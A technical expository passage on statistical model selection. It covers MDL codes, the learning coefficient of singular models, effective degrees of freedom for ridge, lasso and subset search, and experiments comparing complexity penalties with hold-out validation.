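Fechner's law and Stevens's law both have two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalise them equally. Grünwald describes an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples, and AIC and BIC would have chosen the wrong law in all of those.

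Stevens's power function can bend upwards or downwards depending on b, whereas Fechner's logarithm only bends downwards, so Stevens's law can fit more patterns of data. Its Fisher-information term is larger by 3.8, so MDL selects Fechner's law when the two fit about equally well. The 3.8 depends on the ranges allowed for the parameters (b could not exceed 3 in Stevens's law). It stays the same as n grows, so it matters in small samples but eventually becomes negligible next to the difference in fit.

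In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues tested the refined penalty on two theories of how people combine evidence from two sources, such as sight and hearing. One theory averages the two sources, and the other multiplies them and rescales the result. The parameter counts are again equal, but the multiplying theory has about 6,248 distinguishable distributions for every one that the averaging theory has.

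With samples of 20, AIC and BIC chose the multiplying theory 51% of the time when the averaging theory had generated the data, while MDL never did. When the multiplying theory had generated the data, AIC and BIC were always right, but MDL was wrong 11% of the time. With samples of 150, MDL made no errors, while AIC and BIC were still wrong 17% of the time when the averaging theory was true. For a second pair of theories, of nearly equal complexity, MDL did only slightly better than AIC. The correction for functional form therefore helps most when the forms differ greatly and the sample is small, though it can then penalise the flexible theory too heavily.

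### Mixture codes and prequential codes

NML is often hard to compute, but two other codes approximate it. The first is the Bayesian mixture code, whose length is −log₂ of the marginal likelihood under a prior density g(θ). On a countable set of hypotheses, this code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

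BIC drops the terms of this length that stay bounded as n grows. Suppose we keep them and use Jeffreys's prior, which makes g(θ) proportional to √det I(θ). For an exponential family, the prior and curvature terms then combine into the Fisher-information integral, and the penalty equals the NML penalty for large n. MDL uses the prior here to make codes short, so it doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

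The second is the prequential code, in which the sender and receiver predict each observation from the earlier ones. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each observation given its predecessors, so the code length is the sum of −log₂ of those probabilities. Predicting with the current maximum likelihood estimate fails for coins, because after two tails it gives heads a probability of zero, and the code length is infinite if the third toss is heads. Adding half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the counts fixes this and gives the mixture code with Jeffreys's prior. Adding one of each gives the mixture code with a uniform prior.

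A prequential code has no explicit penalty term, but it still penalises extra parameters. According to the derivation of AIC, estimating p parameters from i observations adds about p/(2i) nats to the expected loss on the next observation. Summing this from i = 1 to n gives about (p/2) ln n, the BIC penalty. Leave-one-out cross-validation leads to AIC instead because each of its predictions uses n − 1 observations, whereas the prequential total includes early predictions from very small samples, where a class with many parameters does badly. The known general proofs of the (p/2) ln n penalty for prequential codes assume that the data come from a distribution in the class.

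For the 1,000 tosses, all the codes that allow a biased coin give nearly the same length in bits:

| Code | 600 heads | 520 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Two-part (before rounding θ̂) | 975.9 | 1,003.8 |
| NML | 976.3 | 1,004.2 |
| Mixture or prequential, uniform prior | 975.6 | 1,003.5 |

Some authors treat MDL and BIC as the same method because their leading terms agree, but Grünwald rejects this. In small samples, the bounded terms that BIC drops can determine which model is chosen, as they do between Stevens's and Fechner's laws. As p approaches n, each further parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n bits to the parametric complexity, so BIC penalises it too heavily.

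### Singular models

The expansion with the Fisher-information integral does not hold for singular models such as neural networks. In these models, different parameters can give the same distribution, so the parameter count overstates the number of distinguishable hypotheses.

Watanabe's theory counts volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose distribution is within ε of the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small ε,

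V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. In a regular model the divergence grows with the square of the distance from the true parameter. The set is therefore an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε, its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), and λ = p/2. In a singular model λ is smaller, because a larger region of the parameter space gives nearly the true distribution.

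Consider a model in which y is normal with mean a·b·x and variance 1, with a and b between −1 and 1, and suppose the true mean is zero. The model has two parameters, but every point with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the true distribution. The divergence is proportional to a²b², so V(ε) is the area where |ab| ≤ t, for some t proportional to √ε.

We can calculate this area for positive a and b and multiply by four. Where a is below t, any b will do, which gives an area of t. Where a is above t, b can be at most t/a, and integrating t/a from t to 1 gives t ln(1/t). The total area is

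4t(1 + ln(1/t)),

which for small ε is proportional to √ε ln(1/ε). So λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

The value ½ makes sense because only the product ab affects the distribution. If we replaced ab with a single slope, the model would contain the same hypotheses with p = 1, and λ would again be ½. The multiplicity, however, reflects the redundant description. Choosing a and b uniformly makes products near zero more likely than choosing the slope uniformly would, so a code based on volume gives small slopes shorter codewords.

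### A two-part code for neural networks

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that there is a two-part code for singular models whose length exceeds that of the code based on the true distribution by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded in probability. For a regular model this is the familiar (p/2) log n. For the a·b·x model with n = 1,000, the leading term is 5 bits, compared with 10 under BIC.

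To build the code, sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution in the class is within ε of a grid point. A grid point gets a codeword of length log(V/V(ε)), where V is the volume of the parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters whose distributions are within ε of that point. A distribution that many parameter settings can produce therefore has a short codeword.

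The same trade-off as for the coin makes the best ε proportional to 1/n. The fitted distribution is about 1/n from the truth, so a finer grid adds bits without shortening the data part. If the grid is g times coarser, the data part grows in proportion to g, while the hypothesis part shrinks only by an amount proportional to log g. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives the theorem's two terms.

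The proof assumes a finite set of outcomes, independent observations, a class that contains the true distribution, and probabilities that stay above a positive minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness when the theory is applied to language. They suggest treating each block of training text as one observation, which is reasonable for pretraining but doesn't cover fine-tuning.

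They also tested whether λ predicts how far real networks can be compressed. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, and took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at several points in training. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels, found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and compared this number with an estimate of λ at the trained weights. Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimate needed more levels, and over a selected range of checkpoints the relation was almost exactly linear (R² of at least 0.98).

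Urdshals and colleagues got less regular results with other forms of compression. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with a higher estimated λ mostly tolerated less compression, although the relation flattened late in the largest model's training. Adding noise proportional to each weight's size gave the expected pattern, but adding equal noise to all weights did not. The results of removing attention heads were too erratic to compare with λ.

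The linear fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate to some extent even if they were otherwise unrelated. The theory also predicts that λ is proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number of levels itself. The predicted number of bits is also too small. At a loss tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives λ/p bits per weight. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds and p is at least 14 million, so this is less than a thousandth of a bit, while even two levels take one bit. (The formula is meant for tolerances smaller than 0.5.) The experiments support using λ to rank checkpoints of one model by compressibility, but they don't support the formula.

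Estimating λ is itself difficult. The standard method takes small gradient steps with added noise, so that the weights wander around their trained values, and calculates λ from the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues list three problems with it:

- The theorems that justify this kind of sampling have conditions that don't hold for all neural networks.
- The estimate depends on a "temperature" setting that should cancel out in theory, and the one setting with a theoretical justification is too unstable to use.
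- Values in the hundreds are unrealistic for models with millions or billions of parameters.

They reply that the method is accurate for deep linear networks, where the true λ is known, and that the estimates respond to changes in training settings as a measure of complexity should. They keep the settings fixed within each model and compare only checkpoints of the same model, hoping that any bias is similar across them. They also treat the compression results as an independent check. This is a fair defence of comparing checkpoints, but an analyst who wants to use λ log n as a penalty needs the actual value of λ.

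### What MDL assumes

MDL doesn't need a true distribution to define its criterion. A code length depends only on the data and the code, so whether a class describes the data in 976 bits doesn't depend on what process produced the data. Rissanen thought it a mistake to assume that a distribution had generated the data. For him, noise was the part of the data that a given class can't compress, though another class might. Urdshals and colleagues depart from this view in their theorem, which assumes that the class contains the true distribution.

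The analyst must fix the code before seeing the data, as with the classes and weights in SRM. Once the data are known, it is always possible to design a code that gives them the one-bit codeword 1. Letting the code depend on the sample size alone can be just as bad. If, for each n, the code covers only rules that predict all n tosses with certainty and gives them codewords of equal length, MDL selects whichever rule reproduces the data and overfits at every sample size. Error bounds based on code lengths also require the code to be fixed in advance. This requirement leaves open which code to choose, and there is a philosophical dispute over whether that choice is arbitrary.

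A well-defined criterion also does not guarantee good predictions. Grünwald and Roos warn that unmodified MDL, like Bayesian methods, can perform poorly when every class under consideration is wrong. Grünwald describes classification problems, from his work with Langford, in which a version of MDL that makes no assumptions about the noise keeps selecting classes that are too complex, however large n becomes. Modified versions by Barron and Yamanishi avoid this failure, but their penalties no longer have a natural interpretation as code lengths.

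## What is an effective number of parameters?

Some fitting procedures have no useful parameter count. Ridge regression estimates every coefficient but pulls them all towards zero, and nearest-neighbour averaging has no coefficients at all. For such procedures statisticians use an effective number of parameters, also called effective degrees of freedom. It measures how closely the fitted values follow the observed outcomes, and in ordinary least squares it equals the number of coefficients, p. (*Degrees of Freedom* (2023) warns that in hypothesis testing the same term describes the distribution of a test statistic.) The effective number depends on the fitting procedure and the data, so two procedures that search the same class can have different effective numbers, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the class.

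### Linear smoothers

A linear smoother computes its fitted values as ŷ = Sy, where the matrix S depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes. If y_i rises by 1, ŷ_i rises by the diagonal entry S_ii. In least squares, S is a projection matrix, and the sum of its diagonal entries, called the trace, equals the number of parameters p. The trace extends this count to other linear smoothers.

Suppose each fitted value is the average outcome of the q nearest points, including the point itself. Every diagonal entry of the matrix that maps outcomes to fitted values is then 1/q, so the effective number of parameters, which is the sum of those entries, is n/q, as Allerbo and Schön (2026) note in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. With 100 observations and q = 5, the count is 20. It rises to 100 when q = 1, where the procedure reproduces every outcome, and falls to 1 when q = 100,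 where it predicts the sample mean everywhere.

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus α times the sum of squared coefficients. Let X be the matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each predictor, and let e_1, …, e_p be the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the space of predictors, and it is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate in direction j by e_j/(e_j + α), and Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, give the count as

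Σ e_j/(e_j + α).

With four eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and α = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the effective number of parameters is about 2.49. Raising α to 10 lowers the count to 1.51, and setting α to 0 raises it to 4. The hypothesis class is the same for every α, since every linear function of the four predictors is still available.

### Efron's covariance formula

Variable selection, decision trees and neural networks are not linear smoothers, because the way they combine the outcomes depends on the outcomes themselves. In 1986 Bradley Efron gave a definition that covers any procedure. As in the derivation of C_p, let y_i = m_i + ε_i, where the means m_i are fixed and the noise terms are independent with variance σ². The effective number of parameters is

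df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

For a linear smoother, Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = σ²S_ii, and the formula gives the trace.

The derivation of C_p expressed the expected gap between the training error and the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs as (2/n) Σ Cov(ε_i, ŷ_i). That step holds for any fitting procedure, as Janson, Fithian and Hastie prove in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013), so the gap is always

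2σ²df/n.

Efron called this gap the optimism of the training error. It has the same form as the gap for least squares, with df in place of p, so C_p and AIC can use df in their penalty terms. The result applies only to new outcomes at the old inputs, but Allerbo and Schön list several later versions that also cover unseen inputs.

The definition averages over the noise, and for most procedures the effective number of parameters depends on the unknown means m_i and on σ². A linear smoother is an exception because this number is the trace of its smoother matrix, which depends only on the inputs.

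### Perturbing the outcomes

An analyst with a single data set can't observe the covariances. In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed generalized degrees of freedom, which provide a possible way to estimate them. Ye defined generalized degrees of freedom as the sum, over all observations, of the rate at which each observation's expected fitted value rises as its true mean m_i rises. For normal noise, this sum equals Efron's covariance formula.

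An analyst can estimate the effective number of parameters by adding a small random amount to every outcome, refitting the model, and repeating this many times. For each observation, the analyst then regresses the fitted value on the perturbed outcome. The slope estimates how much the fitted value changes with that outcome, and the sum of the slopes estimates the effective number of parameters. The analyst has to be able to rerun the fitting procedure but doesn't need to know how it works.

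A model with more parts can have fewer effective parameters. Bagging fits a decision tree to each of several resampled copies of the data and averages the trees' predictions. The result has many more splits than one tree, but Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, found on a two-dimensional problem that several bagged trees had fewer generalized degrees of freedom than a single tree.

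### The cost of searching

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) point out in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* that if an analyst picks the predictor most correlated with the outcome and then fits its coefficient, the final model has one coefficient but more than one degree of freedom, because the noise affects the choice of predictor as well as the coefficient. For two useless, uncorrelated predictors, a result of Ye's implies that the number of degrees of freedom is the expected value of the larger of two squared standard normal variables, about 1.64.

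The effective number of parameters grows with the number of candidates searched. Of the 20 useless, uncorrelated predictors, AIC keeps about three. It keeps predictor j if |z_j| exceeds √2, where z_j is the predictor's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Each predictor it keeps adds z_j² to the covariance sum, in units of σ². For a predictor chosen in advance, z_j² averages 1. AIC keeps the predictors whose estimates are large by chance, so their z_j² averages about 3.6. The three or so predictors kept therefore count as about 11.4 parameters, and a penalty based on the number of coefficients in the final model is less than a third of what it should be.

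Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calls the excess over the number of selected variables the "search degrees of freedom". For uncorrelated predictors and a threshold of t standard errors, it is

t Σ [φ(t − b_j) + φ(t + b_j)],

where b_j is the true coefficient in standard errors and φ is the standard normal density. In the example this comes to 8.3. The cost depends on the truth as well as on the number of subsets. With 100 predictors, ten of which have true coefficients of eight standard errors, a threshold that selects about ten variables has almost no search cost, because it finds the same ten every time. One that selects five on average adds more than 30 degrees of freedom, because many sets of five fit about equally well.

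The lasso also selects variables, but without this extra increase in the effective parameter count. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. With uncorrelated predictors, it subtracts a fixed threshold t from each |z_j| and sets the coefficient to zero if the result is negative. With t = √2 it keeps the same three or so predictors as AIC, but each adds |z_j|(|z_j| − t) to the count instead of z_j². On average, this shrinkage exactly cancels the increase from searching, so the count is the expected number of nonzero coefficients.

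Zou and colleagues proved that this holds for correlated predictors too, if the noise is normal, the penalty strength is fixed in advance and the predictors are linearly independent. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends the result to problems with more predictors than observations, for one particular lasso solution. An analyst can therefore estimate the effective number of parameters by counting the nonzero coefficients in a single fit. On a diabetes data set with 64 predictors, Zou and colleagues used this count to select a model with 15 nonzero coefficients by C_p and one with 11 by BIC.

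Tibshirani compared the lasso with best-subset selection in a simulation with 20 observations and ten predictors, many of them strongly correlated. The lasso's degrees of freedom matched its average number of nonzero coefficients. Best-subset selection, which fits the chosen variables by least squares without shrinking their coefficients, had about 9 degrees of freedom when it selected just under three variables on average.

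Ignoring the search for predictors led to an error in work on boosting. In the version at issue, each step makes a small adjustment using whichever predictor currently fits best. One formula for the degrees of freedom used the trace of the matrix that produced the final fit, as if the choice of predictors had been fixed. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, computed the true degrees of freedom in two examples and found that the formula gave values far too low. The formula's developers conceded in *Rejoinder* (2008) that it ignores the effect of the search. They agreed that counting the selected variables is often better. However, that count is too high in the first few steps, when the procedure has barely moved its first coefficient away from zero.

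### When the count exceeds p

Searching for a subset of predictors can use more degrees of freedom than fitting all of them. Suppose there are 100 predictors, each with a true coefficient of eight standard errors. Tibshirani's formula gives about 370 degrees of freedom for a search that selects 50 of them on average, compared with exactly 100 for least squares on all of them.

Janson and colleagues give an example with two observations whose means are unknown. The larger class lets both means vary, so least squares fits both outcomes exactly and uses 2 degrees of freedom. The smaller class requires one of the means to be zero, so least squares keeps the outcome that is larger in absolute value and replaces the other with zero. If both true means equal a large number A and the noise has variance 1, the smaller class uses about 0.56A degrees of freedom, rather than between 1 and 2 as one might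 expect. In a simulation with A = 10,000, the count was about 5,630. A tiny change in the noise can switch which fitted value is about 10,000 and which is zero, so the covariance between outcomes and fitted values is very large.

Setting a mean of 10,000 to zero produces a squared error of about 100 million on new data. The training error understates this by 2 × 5,630, or about 0.01%. The count of 5,630 is large because it is measured in units of the noise variance, which is negligible here compared with the approximation error.

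The effect also occurs in a more ordinary regression. With 50 observations and 15 predictors, Janson and colleagues found that best-subset selection and forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time, both used more than 15 degrees of freedom at some subset sizes below 15. The count then fell to 15 as the class grew to include all 15 predictors. They generated a few data sets before finding one with a strong effect, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

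These cases result from the shape of the class. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The smaller class in the two-observation example consists of two crossing lines, which do not form a convex set. For every closed set that isn't convex, some point outside it has two or more nearest points in the set. If the true means lie at such a point, small amounts of noise make the fit jump between distant parts of the set. Janson and colleagues prove that the effective number of parameters then grows without limit as the noise variance shrinks to zero.

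According to Kaufman and Rosset, the count cannot exceed the dimension when the class is convex, but the count can still fall as the class grows. In their simplest example, y_2 is always 2 and y_1 is uniform between −1 and 1. The smaller class is the segment of the horizontal axis from −1 to 1. The fit's first coordinate then equals y_1, so the count is 1. The larger class is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, which contains that segment. The least-squares fit is now on the edge of the disc, and its first coordinate changes only about half as much as y_1 does, so the count drops to 0.47.

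In one constructed lasso problem with three predictors, a stronger penalty raises both the training error and the degrees of freedom. The stronger penalty also has a higher expected prediction error than a weaker one, so the weaker one is the better choice. This can't happen in penalised ridge regression, because every term in its formula for the degrees of freedom falls as the penalty α rises.

By Efron's identity, the training error of any fixed procedure is still too low by exactly 2σ²df/n in expectation, however strange the value of df. But df can no longer be interpreted as the size of a class, and Janson and colleagues consider the name misleading for that reason. Kaufman and Rosset note that VC penalties, by contrast, always grow with the class.

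The identity also requires the whole procedure to be fixed. Computing the corrected training error for many values of α and keeping the lowest adds another search, so the lowest error tends to be too low. Tibshirani and Rosset study this further bias in *Excess Optimism*.

### Counts from curvature

Refitting a neural network takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead calculate an effective number of parameters from the shape of the training error around the fitted weights. In *The Effective Number of Parameters*, Moody treated the noise as a small disturbance and calculated how far it shifts the weights that minimise the penalised training error. To second order in the noise, the expected gap between test and training error is 2σ²p_eff/n, where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of training examples, and the effective number of parameters p_eff depends on the penalty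 strength α.

The calculation uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised training error with respect to the weights. A change in one outcome moves the weights far in directions where this error is nearly flat and only slightly where it curves steeply. Combining these shifts with their effect on the fitted values gives a matrix like S, whose trace is p_eff. For linear models with a ridge penalty, this trace equals the ridge formula.

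Moody tested the result on training sets of 50 observations, generated by adding noise to a sum of three S-shaped curves. The fitted network was also a sum of three such curves. The full formula agreed, within experimental error, with the number implied by the measured gap between training and test error. A simplified version, which treats the network as linear in its weights near the fitted values, was wrong except at very large α. This supports the full formula, but the test was small, and favourable because the class contained the true curve.

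MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, arrived at the same sum from a Bayesian argument. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/α. MacKay's number of well-determined parameters is

γ = Σ e_j/(e_j + α),

where the e_j are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the misfit to the data, without the prior. In linear regression these are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, so the example above again gives 2.49. A term is close to 1 where the data determine the weight and close to 0 where the prior does.

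MacKay's method chooses α and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, and γ appears in both estimates. At the maximum, the prior variance 1/α equals the sum of squared weights divided by γ, as if the data had supplied γ measurements of it. The noise variance equals the sum of squared residuals divided by n − γ. With 20 observations and the four coefficients of the example, this second divisor is 17.5 instead of the usual 16, because the poorly determined coefficients fit little of the noise. These formulas are approximations for networks, whose misfit isn't quadratic in the weights.

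### The deviance-based count

In 2002 Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed a Bayesian count, p_D, that needs no Hessian. It is the average of the deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) over the posterior distribution of the parameters, minus the deviance at their posterior mean. In linear regression with a normal prior and known noise variance, p_D equals MacKay's γ. With noise variance 1, moving a distance u from the posterior mean in direction j changes the deviance by e_j u² plus a multiple of u. The multiple of u averages to zero over the posterior, and u² averages to the posterior variance, 1/(e_j + α), so direction j contributes e_j/(e_j + α) to p_D.

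Outside such models, p_D has two defects. The first is that it can depend on how we write down the parameter. Suppose a coin lands heads on its only toss, and the prior for the probability of heads is uniform. The average deviance is 1 however we write the parameter, but p_D is 0.19 if the parameter is the probability of heads and 0.37 if it is the log-odds. The prior, the data and the class are the same in both cases, but the two posterior means correspond to different probabilities of heads.

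The count can also be negative. Suppose a single observation of 4 comes from a normal distribution with mean θ² and variance 1, and the prior for θ is flat. The posterior has peaks near θ = 2 and θ = −2, so its mean is zero, which fits the observation badly and makes p_D about −15. Neural networks have the same kind of symmetry, because swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so averaging two equally good settings of the weights can give a bad network.

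### A test on small neural networks

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, compared three counts on networks with one hidden layer and a binary outcome. Ye's method adds a small amount of noise to the outcomes, which is impossible when each is either 0 or 1, so they adapted it by flipping a tenth of the outcomes at a time and refitting. They continued until they had flipped every outcome once, then repeated the whole process 100 times, which takes about 1,000 fits for one data set.

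The second count is the training log-likelihood minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. It should be close to the number of parameters, because AIC and the cross-validated log-likelihood agree in large samples under the usual conditions. The third count, the null degrees of freedom, is twice the average gain in log-likelihood over a constant prediction when the inputs are unrelated to the output.

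In the first simulations, each data set had 200 observations, and the outcomes were random and unrelated to the inputs. Four of the settings show the range of the results.

| Inputs | Hidden units | α | p | Ye's method | Null degrees of freedom | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 10 | 0.01 | 41 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 continuous | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 0.1 | 101 | 116 | 157 | 149 |
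| 8 continuous | 10 | 0.01 | 101 | 178 | 219 | 404 |

The parameter count p is a poor guide to any of the three measures of effective count. The first network has 41 parameters, but its two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so it can produce at most four different predictions and its effective count is below four. The networks with eight continuous inputs have effective counts above p. The three measures roughly agree for the small networks but not for the most flexible one, where cross-validation gives more than twice the value that Ye's method gives.

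Zhou and Landsittel then generated outcomes from a network with the same architecture as the fitted one and compared the results with those for random outcomes. With flexible networks, the cross-validation count was mostly lower when the outcomes followed a real pattern, and the count from Ye's method was mostly higher, which brought the two closer together. With 200 observations, ten inputs, ten hidden units and α = 0.01, the cross-validation count was lower by 224, while the count from Ye's method hardly changed. One exception was the same network with 1,000 observations, for which both counts were higher.

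They explain the pattern by what each method measures. A flexible network fits its training outcomes closely whether or not there is any signal to learn, so its training log-likelihood is similar in both cases. But if the network has learned only noise, it makes confident wrong predictions on held-out data, and the cross-validated log-likelihood falls sharply. The difference between the two log-likelihoods then reflects how badly the network predicts and no longer approximates a number of parameters. Ye's method depends only on how the fitted values respond to changes in the outcomes, so it remains well defined.

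A network whose output weights are all zero predicts the same probability for every input, so the class contains the truth even in the random-outcome case. Zhou and Landsittel therefore aren't quite right to describe this case as misspecification. The large-sample argument fails instead because the model is singular at that truth and the network has too many parameters for 200 observations.

They found a similar pattern in data on 189 births, where the outcome was low birth weight. With ten hidden units and α = 0.01, the network that used all eight candidate predictors had a count of 270 by cross-validation and 125 by Ye's method. The network with the best cross-validated likelihood used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour, and its counts were 8.8 and 9.3. These counts agree partly because of how they selected the network. Choosing the highest cross-validated likelihood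 favours networks with a small gap between training and held-out performance, and that gap is the cross-validation count.

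## How well do penalties choose in experiments, compared with held-out data?

Every penalty so far estimates how far the training error understates the risk. An analyst with data to spare can instead measure the risk by fitting on part of the sample and counting errors on the rest. Experiments can compare the two approaches on simulated data, where the true risk of every fitted hypothesis is known.

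### Choosing on fresh data

Hold-out selection sets aside m of the n examples, fits a hypothesis ĥ_k in each class on the other n − m, and picks the ĥ_k with the lowest error rate on the m held-out examples. However rich the classes are, this last step only compares a finite list of hypotheses, fixed before the held-out data come into play. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply directly. With N hypotheses on the list, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every held-out error rate is within

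ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m))

of the corresponding risk. The selected hypothesis then has a risk at most 2ε above that of the best one on the list.

The bound does not depend on the VC dimension, and it depends on the number of candidates N only through log N. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.055 for ten candidates and 0.094 for a million. For an infinite sequence of classes, the held-out error rate needs the extra term √(log k/m) from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. They use it to recover the main result of Lugosi and Nobel with a much simpler estimate.

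The price is that each ĥ_k comes from a smaller sample. Cross-validation reduces this cost by splitting the data into, say, ten parts, holding out each part in turn and averaging the ten error rates. Every example then helps with both fitting and testing. But the ten test results are no longer independent, so the simple bound above doesn't cover their average. (Leave-one-out, the version that Stone related to AIC, is the extreme case with n parts.)

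### The intervals experiment

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, chose a task on which they could carry out ERM exactly, so that the optimiser couldn't cause a poor result. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and H_k contains the functions that switch between 0 and 1 at most k times. The true function has 100 intervals of equal width with alternating labels. Noise flips each label in the sample with probability η, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They averaged the results over ten trials at each sample size.

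They compared three methods. The first minimises a version of Vapnik's SRM penalty,

R_n(ĥ_k) + (k/n)(1 + √(1 + n R_n(ĥ_k)/k)).

The first method omits a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's formula because that factor made the method uncompetitive. The second is a two-part MDL code that lists the sample points where the function switches and then the points it gets wrong. This takes about H(k/n) + H(R_n(ĥ_k)) bits per example, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The third, called cross-validation in the study, uses a single split that holds out a tenth of the sample.

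At η = 0.2, single runs put the minimum of each penalised score at roughly these numbers of switches:

| n | Vapnik's penalty | MDL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 650 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 |

Vapnik's penalty underfit small samples, choosing too few intervals until it reached 100 at about n = 1,500. At small sample sizes, MDL picked the shortest function that reproduced every label, including the noisy ones, so its error stayed near the noise rate of 0.2. MDL still had the lowest risk of the three methods below about 1,000 examples, because overfitting did less harm there than missing most of the intervals. From 1,000 to about 2,500 examples, Vapnik's penalty was best, by a wide margin over MDL, and for larger samples all three were close. Hold-out was not the best method at any sample size, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty.

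MDL overfits for so long because, at smaller sample sizes, the overfitted function gives the shorter total code. At n = 2,000, encoding the labels with the correct 100-switch function takes H(0.05) + H(0.2), or about 1.01 bits per label, which is more than sending them uncompressed. A function that reproduces all the noisy labels has about 676 switches, by the formula of Kearns and colleagues, and takes 0.92 bits per label. At n = 4,000 the correct function gives the shorter code, at 0.89 bits per label compared with 0.91 for the overfitted one.

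Without noise, all three methods settled quickly on 100. With more noise, Vapnik's penalty kept underfitting up to slightly larger sample sizes, and MDL kept overfitting up to much larger ones. At η = 0.4, MDL was still reproducing the noise with 15,000 examples, and the same calculation suggests that it would need about 35,000 to stop. Hold-out also became more erratic as the noise increased, mainly in small samples.

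The code they call "MDL-inspired" is one of many possible codes. A better one might switch earlier, so I wouldn't judge MDL in general by this result.

The penalties can be rescaled, but no single multiplier tested worked at every sample size. Halving Vapnik's penalty reduced the error in small samples, but the method then overfitted larger ones and took longer than MDL to return to 100. Multiplying the MDL penalty by 1.25 made MDL choose no switches until n was close to 2,000.

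### Why no fixed penalty wins everywhere

Kearns and colleagues then proved that the trouble extends to any rule that minimises a score which depends only on the training error and k/n and increases in both. For each n, they constructed two problems such that every rule of this kind does badly on at least one.

In the first problem, the true label is always 0, noise flips some labels, and the classes are the interval functions again. The best choice is k = 0, although the training error falls steadily as k grows. In the second, the inputs are long strings of bits, and H_k contains the parity functions of the first k bits. Each parity function indicates whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd. The true function is the parity of the first n/2 bits, so H_{n/2} contains it and every smaller class does no better than guessing. The second problem is also diluted with trivial examples,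 which lowers all its error rates.

Suppose a rule succeeds on the second problem by choosing some K of at least n/2. On that problem, the score at K is then no higher than the score at any small k. The first problem has higher training error at small k, so its scores there are at least as high as the second problem's. Its training error at K is zero, so its score at K is no higher than the second problem's. The rule must therefore reject the small classes on the first problem too, where they are the right choice. Hold-out succeeds on both problems because held-out error directly measures how well each hypothesis predicts.

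(The proof describes the training error of the parities as staying near ½ until k = n/2. ERM over 2^k parities would in fact bring it down to about 0.11 just before that point. The argument survives, since it needs only an upper limit on this error.)

They concede that the two problems have to be tuned to n and that parity functions are untypical. Bartlett and Mendelson conclude that fixed penalties can't be universally effective, which is a reason to measure the penalty on the sample. The theorem doesn't cover penalties measured this way, and in later experiments on the intervals task, Rademacher penalties did better than both Vapnik's penalty and cross-validation over a wide range of sample sizes. However, Rademacher penalties don't solve the parity problem. Without the dilution, the maximal discrepancy of H_{n/2} is about 1 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.78, which is larger than the drop in training error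 from ½ to zero.

If hold-out reserves m of n examples for validation, then with high probability its risk is at most the risk that any other method would achieve with n − m examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/m). This requires only that the index of the class the other method chooses grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Hold-out can do much worse than a method that uses all n examples if the risk drops suddenly between n − m and n. A smaller m makes that less likely but increases the added term. Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, studies how to divide the sample using the rates at which the approximation and estimation errors change.

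### Tuning capacity on handwritten digits

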